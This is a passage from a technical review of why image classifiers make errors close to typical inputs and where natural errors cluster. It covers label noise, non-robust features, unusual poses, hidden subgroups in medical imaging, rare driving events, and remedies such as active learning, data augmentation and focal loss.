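Images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others, so they occupy something like a thin sheet. Suppose a sheet of paper, red on the left and blue on the right, lies on a table, and a card stands upright along the line between the colours. The card can lean until it is almost flat and still separate red from blue perfectly, but every point on the paper is then close to the card, in a direction almost perpendicular to the paper.

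Tanay and Griffin calculated how little this tilting affects accuracy. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. If the data did not vary in the second direction, the boundary could tilt to almost 90° without changing any labels.

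Their experiments suggest that overfitting causes the tilt. They trained linear classifiers on the 3s and 7s with different amounts of *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages large weights. Under strong regularisation, the weights pointed only 4° away from the line between the average 3 and the average 7, compared with 83° under weak regularisation. The weakly regularised classifier fitted the training digits almost perfectly but made more errors on new ones, and the changes that turned digits into adversarial examples were harder to see.

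The half-noise images showed the same effect more sharply. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of them with pure noise, so that no rule could predict their labels. A regularised classifier left most of those labels unfitted and tilted by only 3°, while an unregularised one fitted every label and tilted by 87°. Barely visible changes fooled the unregularised classifier, and these changes looked like meaningless static, like those that fool deep networks.

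That resemblance is the main reason to extend the account to deep networks, and Tanay and Griffin offered the extension only as a hypothesis. A deep network's boundary is curved, so no single angle describes it. They found that the usual penalty on weights stopped working when they rescaled the pixel values before training, which suggests that the penalty would not simply carry over to the features inside a network.

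### Fitting wrong labels exactly

Large training sets contain mislabeled examples, and modern networks often fit every label, including the wrong ones, which statisticians call *interpolation*. Interpolation can do surprisingly little harm to test accuracy, but Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that it can put errors very close to correctly classified inputs.

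Their theorem assumes that every input has some chance of receiving a wrong label. Let f* be the best possible classifier, and let Aₙ be the set of inputs on which a classifier trained on n examples disagrees with f*. Suppose the classifier fits all n labels exactly and also approaches the accuracy of f* as n grows. Then

μ(Aₙ) → 0

and yet, for any distance ε, a large enough training set will almost certainly put every input within 2ε of Aₙ. The proof is short.

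1. Cover the set of possible inputs with a finite number of balls of radius ε.
2. Wrong labels can occur anywhere, so with enough data every ball will almost certainly contain a mislabelled training example.
3. The classifier reproduces that wrong label, which makes the example itself an error.
4. Every input in the ball is within 2ε of that example.

One of the classifiers that Belkin and colleagues studied shows how the total probability of error can shrink. It averages the labels of the nearest training examples, giving each label a weight that grows without limit as the distance to its example approaches zero. Exactly at a mislabelled example, the wrong label has infinite weight, so the classifier outputs it. A short distance away, the correctly labelled neighbours outweigh it. More data add more of these wrong patches, but the patches shrink fast enough that their total probability falls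 to zero.

This result makes precise what Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013, that errors have vanishing probability but come arbitrarily close to every input. It describes the limit of infinite training data, and with any finite training set the patches of error are a measurable distance apart. The proof that errors become dense applies to any classifier that fits noisy labels exactly, including a neural network. Their probability vanishes only if the classifier also approaches the best possible accuracy, which Belkin and colleagues proved for a nearest-neighbour method but not for networks.

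The amount of data needed for this effect depends on how the inputs are spread. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) considered data that fall into a limited number of tight groups, each with one correct label. If there are 1,000 equally common groups and 1% of training labels are wrong, their formula shows that about 1.15 million training examples are enough to put a mislabelled one in every group with at least 99% probability. For any classifier that fits those labels, an attacker can then cause an error on every input with a change no larger than the diameter of a group.

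Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, removed the requirement that the data fall into such groups. They proved that with enough examples, any classifier that fits randomly flipped labels is open to attack on at least a quarter of inputs. For MNIST with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, they estimate that this takes more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, while experiments show a strong effect with 50,000. A better proof could not close this gap without further assumptions, because for data spread over a sphere in n dimensions, they constructed classifiers that fit 1.01ⁿ noisy labels (about 19 trillion when n is 3,072) and remain robust almost everywhere.

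The way networks fit wrong labels must therefore make matters worse than the theorem requires. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one possibility with data along a line in a plane. Each mislabelled point creates a wrong region shaped like a T. The narrow foot of the T touches the line only at that point, so accuracy hardly drops. But the wide bar runs parallel to the line, just above many correctly labelled points, and a slight upward push moves any of them into it.

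Experiments confirm that fitting wrong labels can do this kind of harm. Sanyal and colleagues made thousands of noisy copies of one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, flipped some of the labels, and trained networks until they fitted every label. At one noise setting, the test error stayed near zero over a range of flip rates while the error under attack jumped. Inside the network, most adversarial examples lay near mislabelled training examples. Adversarial examples were far less common early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

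Human labelling mistakes seem to matter much less than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which three people chose each label by majority vote, and about 9% of the labels were wrong. These networks were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels, and clearly more robust than networks trained with the same share of random mistakes. People tend to mislabel unusual images, so each mistake affects few nearby images. The networks trained on the original labels were still easy to attack, and Sanyal and colleagues concluded that fitting label noise explains only part of the vulnerability seen in practice.

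Sanyal and colleagues suggested that errors may also lie close because a network represents its classes too coarsely. They trained one network on the 100 detailed classes of CIFAR-100 and then merged its outputs into the dataset's broader categories. It was more robust, at every perturbation size they tried, than a network trained directly on the broader categories. Both networks were trained on the same images, so better labelling can move errors further away by adding detail as well as by correcting mistakes.

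### Faint patterns that do predict the label

A network may also be sensitive to small changes because small details help it classify images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *non-robust* if a small deliberate change can reverse that correlation. For example, a faint texture might be common in photographs of cats and rare in photographs of dogs. People ignore the texture, but training only for accuracy rewards a network for using it.

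To test the idea, they took each CIFAR-10 training image and chose a new label at random. They then changed the image slightly, by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network gave it the new label. A picture that still looked like a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these altered images, nearly all of which looked mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

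With random relabelling, some visible features may still match the new label by chance. To rule this out, Ilyas and colleagues ran another version in which they relabelled every image as the next class on a fixed list, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right on ordinary images. It could only have learned this from the slight changes, so these must have contained patterns common in real images of the new class. This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images will pick up many of the same patterns.

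Published replies narrowed the conclusion. Gabriel Goh found that visible features accounted for some of the accuracy in the random version, but found no such effect in the fixed-list version. Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn something useful from another network's mistakes even when nobody alters the images, so the original result may partly reflect knowledge passed on through the labels.

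Preetum Nakkiran's reply gives the strongest evidence against the claim that all adversarial examples are features. He constructed small changes that fooled one network but did not transfer to others. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with them, the new network did not learn to classify ordinary images. He also built a simple problem in which the only useful feature, brightness, was robust. Networks that fitted wrong labels in this problem were still easy to fool. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a single network, although the standard attacks that Ilyas and colleagues used clearly exploited real patterns.

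### Class regions that fill pixel space

In the most recent of these accounts, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a class's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. For the class "cat", this includes images no camera would ever take. To sample the manifold, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in the class passes 0.9.

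They then measure how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions, the *participation ratio* is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio measures roughly how many directions a set of images varies in. It equals 1 if all the variation runs along one direction and 3,072 if CIFAR-10-sized images vary equally in every direction. The ratio was about 3,060 for the class regions of a standard network with 94.8% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's class regions had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

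Samples from such a region look like static. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed something similar in 2014, when they gave an MNIST network 10,000 images of pure noise and it assigned 98% of them to some digit with a probability above one half. Salvatore and colleagues argue that if the cat region fills nearly all of pixel space, every picture of a dog must be close to it.

They tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. The class regions of the more robust networks had fewer dimensions and were further from random images. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. In a few of their classes with the lowest ratios (between 80 and 140 for one network), the samples began to look like deer, dogs and horses.

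Salvatore and colleagues explain why dimension should affect distance by modeling a class region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly (D − d)/6, plus a term that depends on the ellipsoid's size. With D = 3,072, this squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

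The model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its magnitude. The usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 per pixel value allows a squared distance of only about 3, so an attacker could not reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. Dimension is also a poor measure of size, because a tiny ball and a huge one both have a participation ratio of 3,072.

The sampling method also complicates the result. Each search starts from its own noise image, and the noise varies equally in all directions. If the search soon reaches the region, its samples will still be spread out like the noise, so their participation ratio will be close to the maximum. A high ratio and a short distance are then partly the same finding. An experiment with CLIP, a network that matches images to text, supports this, since the region for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as the region for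 "a photo of a bedroom". The low ratios of the robust networks are more informative, because those searches had to travel a long way. But none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to have smaller class regions, so the correlation does not show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Wrong labels and non-robust features could both make a boundary tilt. It can tilt along a direction of low variance because that direction helps to classify new images, or only because the tilt separates a few mislabelled training images from their neighbours. Tanay and Griffin saw signs of both in their handwritten digits. As they weakened the regularisation, the growing tilt first reduced the test error and then increased it. Training should therefore be able to remove a tilt caused by overfitting without reducing accuracy, but removing a useful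 pattern should reduce it somewhat.

The conflict is over the shape of the error regions. Belkin and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier has a small, separate patch of error around each mislabelled example, much like the pockets that Goodfellow and colleagues rejected. Tabacof and Valle found that many errors in real networks persist when noise is added to the input. Many errors also carry over to other networks. Small, separate patches would explain neither finding. Mislabelled examples can still be a cause if fitting them distorts the boundary over a wide area, as it did with the half-noise images.

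Oversized class regions are compatible with all the other explanations because they describe the outcome of training more than its cause. A network could develop them because its decision boundary tilts, because it uses non-robust features, or because its training images never included static.

Errors can also lie close to typical points when the training data has no wrong labels or directions of low variance. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on points from concentric spheres, where every label was correct and the points varied equally along all 500 axes. The networks still had errors close to typical points. The simplest network had them because it was trained on too little data.

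## On which natural inputs do errors cluster?

Errors on unaltered images tend to cluster where the training data has few similar examples, where a cue that usually predicts the label is missing, where the labels are wrong or too coarse, and where bad light or a faulty sensor spoils many images at once. These causes often occur together. An overturned lorry, for example, is rare in training data and lacks the upright outline that a network may have learned to depend on.

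### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, on detailed 3D computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. In ordinary views, the network labelled 83% of the rendered pictures correctly, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs. They then placed each object at random positions and angles in front of the camera. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of these poses.

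Alcorn and colleagues found that the network was correct only in small, isolated regions of the possible poses. Starting from a pose that the network got right, they randomly changed one of the object's three position coordinates or three rotation angles. This caused an error between 42% and 83% of the time, depending on which one they changed, and a tilt of about 8° could be enough. Similar vehicles failed in the same poses, with the network getting all 15 four-wheeled vehicles wrong in 83% of the sampled poses.

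The 3.09% figure measures the network's performance on one artificial group of inputs, so it can't be read as an error rate on roads, where poses such as an upside-down bus are seldom seen. Some of the random positions also put the object far from the camera, and most correct answers came from poses close to the camera.

Alcorn and colleagues also retrained another network, AlexNet, on misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Learning what one bus looks like from many angles barely helped AlexNet recognize a different bus. The retraining used only one object per class, however, and they acknowledged that using many more objects might work better.

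Later networks recognize rotated objects better, though most still fall well short of people. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks 51 objects, upright and rotated, and asked them to choose between two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
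| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Ollikka and colleagues chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because they had fooled another network, EfficientNet, so the set was harder than a random sample. The five vision networks averaged 80% on the pictures EfficientNet had got right and 54% on those it had got wrong, which suggests that different networks tend to fail on the same pictures. People with unlimited time did equally well on both. Gemini's score shows that a neural network can handle these poses, but it is unclear whether Gemini's design or its training data made the difference.

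Vision-language models such as Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude answer questions about images in words. *Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) found a related weakness in 12 such models. They could tell whether an object had turned between two pictures 87.8% of the time, but when they had to compare the angle with 90°, their accuracy was 37.9%, against 33.3% for guessing and 93.3% for people. This tests reasoning about rotation, and a model could fail it and still recognise an overturned lorry.

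A small drop in accuracy on unusual views can mean that a model already does badly on ordinary ones. When *Seeing Across Views* (2025) turned robot camera images upside down, strong vision-language models got worse at spatial questions. Weaker models such as GPT-4.1-mini were already doing badly on the upright images, and their accuracy hardly changed.

### Misleading cues and hidden subgroups

A cue can predict the label well across a whole dataset and still fail in the cases that matter most. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this in a network that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors usually treat a collapsed lung with a tube called a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" show one. A radiologist reviewing the network's errors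 noticed that many missed cases had no drain, and then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. AUC is the chance that the network gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. Doctors had already treated the patients with drains, who made up 80% of the cases, so the overall score mostly reflected treated patients. The network did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

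The label "pneumothorax" did not separate treated patients from untreated ones, so the problem was not visible in the original test results. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*. Pedestrian datasets can hide subgroups in the same way. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) sorted pedestrians by posture and found that detectors missed more of those who were seen from the side, had their legs together, or had their lower body hidden, for example by a parked car. People with their legs together are often standing still, perhaps waiting to cross.

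Rarity alone does not determine where errors cluster. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied X-rays of bones and joints labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". Metal implants appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases, but they are easy to see, and the network's AUC on them was 0.98, compared with 0.91 overall. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal cases, but the AUC was only 0.76. Its signs are subtle, and only 60% of these cases were originally labelled abnormal.

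A group of inputs can also account for most of the errors without having a high error rate. A hip-fracture network detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of one type, cervical fractures. Cervical fractures were about an eighth of the cases, but the published rates imply that they made up roughly 7 of the 12 or so fractures the network missed.

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, automated the search for misleading cues in vision-language models. For each object, the search runs as follows.

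1. GPT-4 lists up to 32 things that often appear alongside the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant.
2. An object detector ranks a large set of images by how clearly each of these things is visible.
3. The model under test says whether the object is present in the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking.
4. The search keeps the cue that makes the largest difference to the answers.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from February 2026, was one of the newest models tested. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it recognised objects 96.9% of the time with the strongest cue present and 86.4% without it. It reported objects that were not there in 6.8% of images with the cue and 0.3% of images without it. Its errors therefore cluster on objects outside their usual setting and on usual settings without the object.

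Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect somewhat, and images without the cue may be harder for other reasons, such as a smaller object. The cue's role is clearer in another experiment, in which Hosseini and colleagues removed the parts of each COCO image that showed the object. Qwen2-VL, an earlier model, still reported the object in 35% of images with the cue and 15% of those without. When the researchers told three models to focus on key details and avoid misleading background cues, all three still reported more absent objects in images with the cue.

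### Darkness, glare and runs of bad frames

A sensor problem can spoil many images in a row. If a detector missed a pedestrian in 10% of frames and each miss were independent, the chance of missing the same person in ten successive frames would be one in ten billion. But if glare from low sun causes the misses, it may affect all ten frames, making a run of ten misses about as likely as the glare itself. Trackers can bridge a gap of a frame or two, so consecutive errors are more dangerous than the same number spread out.

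Darkness mainly makes detectors miss objects. *MobileOcc* (2025), which presents a dataset for mobile robots, reports a manual check of 300 frames in which the detector missed more people at night, while false alarms remained uncommon.

Darkness affects some sensors more than others. *WorkIng* (2026) tested three detectors on highway work zones at night, using mean average precision, a standard detection score from 0 to 1. PETR, which uses only cameras, scored 0.33. CenterPoint, which uses lidar, and BEVFusion, which combines lidar with cameras, both scored 0.78. For trailers, PETR scored 0.01 and the other two scored over 0.4. Lidar supplies its own light, but it also measures distance better than cameras even in daylight, so darkness may explain only part of the gap.

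### Grouping errors by cause

Inspecting thousands of errors by hand is slow, and an inspector may overlook a small group. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduces HUDD, a method that sorts the errors before inspection. For every misclassified test image, HUDD works backwards from the output to calculate how much each unit inside the network contributed to the wrong answer, producing a heatmap of the network's internal activity. It then groups errors with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that similar internal activity points to a similar cause.

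Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to six networks, most of them for monitoring drivers. One network classified the direction of a driver's gaze into eight classes and made 5,371 errors on simulated test images. HUDD sorted these errors into 16 groups, so an engineer who looked at five images from each group would inspect only 1.5% of them.

The groups had different causes and needed different repairs. In some, the gaze was close to the boundary between two classes, and more training images might help. In another, the eye looked straight ahead, which none of the eight classes covered, so the engineers would have to add a class. A group with barely visible pupils came from unrealistic head positions in the simulator.

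Any clustering algorithm will produce groups, whether or not the images in them share a cause of error. Fahmy and colleagues therefore used the simulator's settings, such as gaze angle and head position, to check whether each group matched a cause they had listed beforehand. About 87% of the groups matched for gaze, 88% for head pose and 57% for drowsiness. Some of the unmatched groups had causes missing from the list. In two head-pose groups, for instance, the simulated people had visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images.

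HUDD also chose new images for retraining, which raised accuracy by 0.3 to 30 percentage points across the six networks. Simpler methods that used the same number of newly labelled images came within about 2 points of HUDD every time. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from having more data, and HUDD's main benefit was the diagnosis.

Other searches group images by the network's internal description, which works only if that description separates the failing group from the rest. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a basic clustering algorithm on the pneumothorax cases. Chest drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster, so a radiologist could have spotted the pattern. The same algorithm found nothing useful on the bone and joint X-rays.

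Failures caused by how an image was taken can be especially hard to find this way. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages networks to ignore such differences, so the affected images may not be close together in the network's internal description. Even when a cluster is real, *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) notes that developers who do not know what its images have in common cannot tell what new data to collect. None of these methods can find a failing group that is missing from the test images.

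### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that safety-critical events are so rare, among so many possible driving situations, that most data contain almost no information about them. They say that ordinary examples in driving perception often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, and that the usual methods for rebalancing training data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

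Training estimates the gradient of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step. If one example in a million shows a critical event and each batch holds 256 examples, about one batch in 3,900 contains such an example. In the remaining batches, the gradient depends only on ordinary examples.

Liu and Feng prove how noisy this can make the gradient. Let p be the probability that an example is critical, let Y be one component of the gradient from a single example, and let μ be the average of Y. They compare the usual estimate of μ, which averages Y over the whole batch, with one that first sets Y to zero for every ordinary example. They assume that the gradients of ordinary examples average to zero, and that Y² has the same average for critical and ordinary examples.

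1. Because the ordinary gradients cancel out, both estimates are correct on average.
2. For a single example, the variance is E[Y²] − μ² if ordinary gradients count, and pE[Y²] − μ² if they are set to zero.
3. Since p is less than 1, pE[Y²] − μ² is at most p(E[Y²] − μ²).
4. The usual estimate therefore has at least 1/p times the variance of the estimate that uses only critical examples.

When p is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times larger, and the typical random error is at least a thousand times larger. The variance ratio grows in proportion to 1/p. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in 1/p.

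The assumptions describe an extreme case. Liu and Feng expect critical and ordinary gradients to be about equally large mainly at the start of training, when the weights are still random. Later, examples that the network already gets right produce small gradients and add less noise. Ordinary gradients may also not cancel in perception, because training on pictures of ordinary pedestrians can help a network recognize unusual ones. The million-fold figure therefore comes from a simplified model and was not measured in a real perception network.

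Whatever the exact figure, a system fails less often as it improves, so each further mile of driving yields fewer examples of the remaining failures. Dangerous runs of errors are even rarer than single errors.

### Planner failures that do not cluster

Some dangerous perception errors do not belong to any broad group. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for small perception errors that would make a simulated car crash. They altered the planner's list of detected vehicles rather than the camera images, by shifting a vehicle's position, turning it slightly or deleting it briefly. They first tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors in each scenario caused no collisions, then tested two planners in five scenarios.

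The search began by hiding one vehicle just long enough to cause a collision, then restored as many detections as possible without preventing the collision. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 390 was enough to cause a collision when combined with position errors averaging 6 centimetres and small orientation errors. Most of the error sequences the search found scored better than 99% of the real detector's results on a standard detection measure.

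Sadeghi and colleagues then randomly changed each harmful sequence by adding position noise and by deleting or restoring detections. As the changes grew, the collisions soon disappeared, while the detection score stayed high for longer. They concluded that these failures are "relatively isolated" among the planner's possible inputs. When Tabacof and Valle tried a similar noise test on image classifiers, the wrong labels often persisted.

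The search method may make the failures look more isolated than they are. It keeps improving the detections as long as the car still crashes, so it tends to finish at the edge of a failing region. Random noise would remove about half the failures at the edge of even a large region with a flat boundary. Sadeghi and colleagues describe the failures as small regions rather than single points.

Isolated failures are hard to handle with the methods that work on clusters. An engineer who finds one can't identify a kind of scene to collect more data on, and random tests on nearby inputs will mostly pass. Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of such failures, so they could not say whether it was low enough to be safe.

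## How do better data and weighted losses reduce harmful errors?

Engineers can reduce harmful errors before deployment by changing the training images, correcting the labels, or weighting some errors more heavily in the loss. These methods often work well on errors that engineers already know about and can collect examples of. They help much less with scenes that nobody anticipated, and some improve accuracy on one group of inputs while reducing it on another.

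### Collecting the scenes a network gets wrong

Test vehicles record far more driving than people could label, and nearly all of it is routine. According to *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026), Waymo picked out 11 kinds of rare scene, such as flocks of birds crossing the road, from 6.4 million miles of driving. Together, these scenes made up 0.03% of the data.

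Engineers therefore search the logs and label only what looks useful. Waymo built *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, by searching logs with hand-written rules and AI models that interpret both images and text. *Rekall* (2019) describes a self-driving car company's rule for finding traffic lights that seem to change colour several times in quick succession. People then check whether the light really changed, and the detector's errors become new training examples.

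Rules like these find only the kinds of scene that someone has thought of. *Active learning* uses the network's own outputs to choose images:

1. Engineers train a detector on the labelled images they have.
2. They run it on unlabelled recordings and score each image by how uncertain the detector is.
3. People label the images with the highest scores.
4. The engineers add these images to the training set, retrain the detector and repeat the process.

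At NVIDIA, Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, used a group of separately trained detectors and scored images by how much the detectors disagreed. If detector i gives a probability pᵢ that an object is present, and p̄ is the average over N detectors, the score is

H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(pᵢ)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty in bits. If one of two detectors gives 95% and the other gives 5%, the score is 0.71. If both give 50%, it is zero, because they agree that the image is ambiguous.

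Haussmann and colleagues used eight detectors to choose 19,000 frames from 2 million night images, and experts picked another 19,000 by hand. The automatically chosen frames improved detection scores by 5.9 points out of 100 for bicycles and 3.3 for people, compared with 1.4 and 0.7 for the experts' frames. This comparison somewhat favours the automatic method, because half of the test images came from its own selection. On test images chosen only by the experts, its advantage was smaller. The gains for bicycles were 3.2 points with the automatic method and 2.3 with the experts' frames, and the gains for people were almost equal.

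The retrained detectors scored about the same as before on NVIDIA's original test set, so that score alone would not have shown any benefit from the new data.

Disagreement between detectors can't reveal an error that they all make confidently. *Detecting Work Zones in SHRP 2 NDS Videos Using Deep Learning* (2018) notes that finding such errors would mean inspecting every prediction, which defeats the purpose of active learning. *Failing to Learn* (2017) partly solves this by comparing similar frames. If a detector finds a car in one frame but not in the frame before, it probably missed the car in the earlier frame. This method can't find an object that the detector misses in every frame.

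In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) selected objects by rarity instead. They trained a 3D detector on 10% of a Waymo dataset, then used a second model to estimate how unusual the detector's internal description of each remaining object was. People labelled the most unusual objects, and a more powerful offline detector labelled the rest.

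With automatic labels alone for the remaining 90%, the detector did as well on ordinary vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels. But on vehicles longer than 7 metres, its average precision was 0.44, compared with 0.60 for the detector trained on human labels. Adding human labels for the rarest 3% of the remaining objects raised this to 0.57, and adding them for 6% was enough to match the other detector. The method saved a great deal of labelling, but large vehicles were still a problem. Even the detector trained entirely on human labels scored only 0.60 on them, compared with 0.90 on ordinary vehicles.

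Sometimes the choice of images hardly matters. When Fahmy and colleagues retrained networks on images chosen by HUDD, most of the gain came from having more data.

Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection* that training one driving detector takes up to 282 GPU hours, and active learning repeats that training in every round.

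### Training on altered copies

*Data augmentation* means training on altered copies of images with their original labels. The simplest alterations are flips, crops and changes of brightness. AugMix blends differently altered copies of an image and penalises the network if its outputs for different versions of the image differ. Augmentation can greatly reduce errors on blurred, noisy or badly lit images. However, Sutton and colleagues found that adding plain random noise to training images does little against deliberate attacks.

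Researchers usually measure this on test images with simulated damage, such as CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to the CIFAR-10 test images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the best result at the time. They mixed real training images with AI-generated ones, then repainted some of them in the styles of 1,000 paintings. Repainting replaces the textures of objects but mostly keeps their shapes, so the network has to rely more on shape. The method also achieved the best result on a harder benchmark, TinyImageNet-C, but it classified only 50.9% of the images correctly.

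A network may score well on simulated damage only because its training alterations looked like the test damage. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) investigated this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, using ImageNet-C, the corresponding benchmark for ImageNet. They created 30 new kinds of damage and kept the 10 that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, as measured by a network's internal representation of the images. They adjusted the strength of the new damage so that a network trained with only standard augmentation would have about the same error rate on both sets.

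| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new damage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard flips and crops | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment (distortions made inside another network) with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix kept more than half of its advantage over standard augmentation on the new damage, while Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its own. On small CIFAR-10 images, Patch Gaussian cut the error rate on one kind of noise from 42.9% to 9.0%, but raised it on simulated colour fringes, a common lens defect, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

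In the same experiments, Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of two kinds of damage and gradually reduced the share of one of them. The error rate on that kind stayed low until its share was almost zero. A broad mixture of alterations can therefore protect against many kinds of damage at once, as long as a few of the altered images resemble each kind.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared how well many networks labelled street scenes pixel by pixel under simulated damage and in real bad conditions. The average scores had a correlation of 0.76, and Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that simulated damage is a reliable substitute overall. The correlation was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and it was 0.27 between simulated brightness changes and real night scenes. A network's score in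 simulated fog therefore accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog, so an engineer would learn little from it about how well a car will drive in fog.

Augmentation can also fail to help on naturally degraded photographs. *Towards Robust Semantic Correspondence* (2025) tested networks that match points between two pictures, such as the same ear on two different dogs. Without extra augmentation, the score on real degraded photographs was 62.8. AugMix lowered it to 61.0, and AutoAugment, which searches for a good set of alterations, lowered it to 57.5. The best combination of methods raised it to 64.5. Some newer methods learn what snow or rain looks like from real images and add it to training pictures. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) argues that these learned effects reflect real conditions better than fixed formulas do, but someone must still choose the conditions.

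### Concentrating on hard examples

An object detector checks thousands of positions in each image, and nearly all of them are empty background that it classifies easily. The usual *cross-entropy* loss for one position is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Each easy position adds little to the total, but thousands of them together can outweigh a missed pedestrian. *Focal loss*, which Tsung-Yi Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies the loss by a factor that shrinks as p approaches 1:

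−(1 − p)^γ log p

Suppose a network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 at each of 10,000 background positions and 0.1 at one pedestrian. Under cross-entropy, the background contributes a loss of about 100 and the pedestrian 2.3, or 2% of the total. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the background contributes 0.01 and the pedestrian 1.9, which is over 99% of the total.

*Hard-example mining* has a similar effect, because engineers choose difficult examples and train on them more often. In another experiment, Haussmann and colleagues let their selection method pick images already in the training set, so difficult images appeared several times. After three rounds, the detector had trained on 402,000 distinct images and scored 73.2, compared with 69.0 for a detector trained on the full set of about 850,000. The score for bicycles rose from 55.6 to 65.3, while the score for cars fell from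 92.3 to 91.9.

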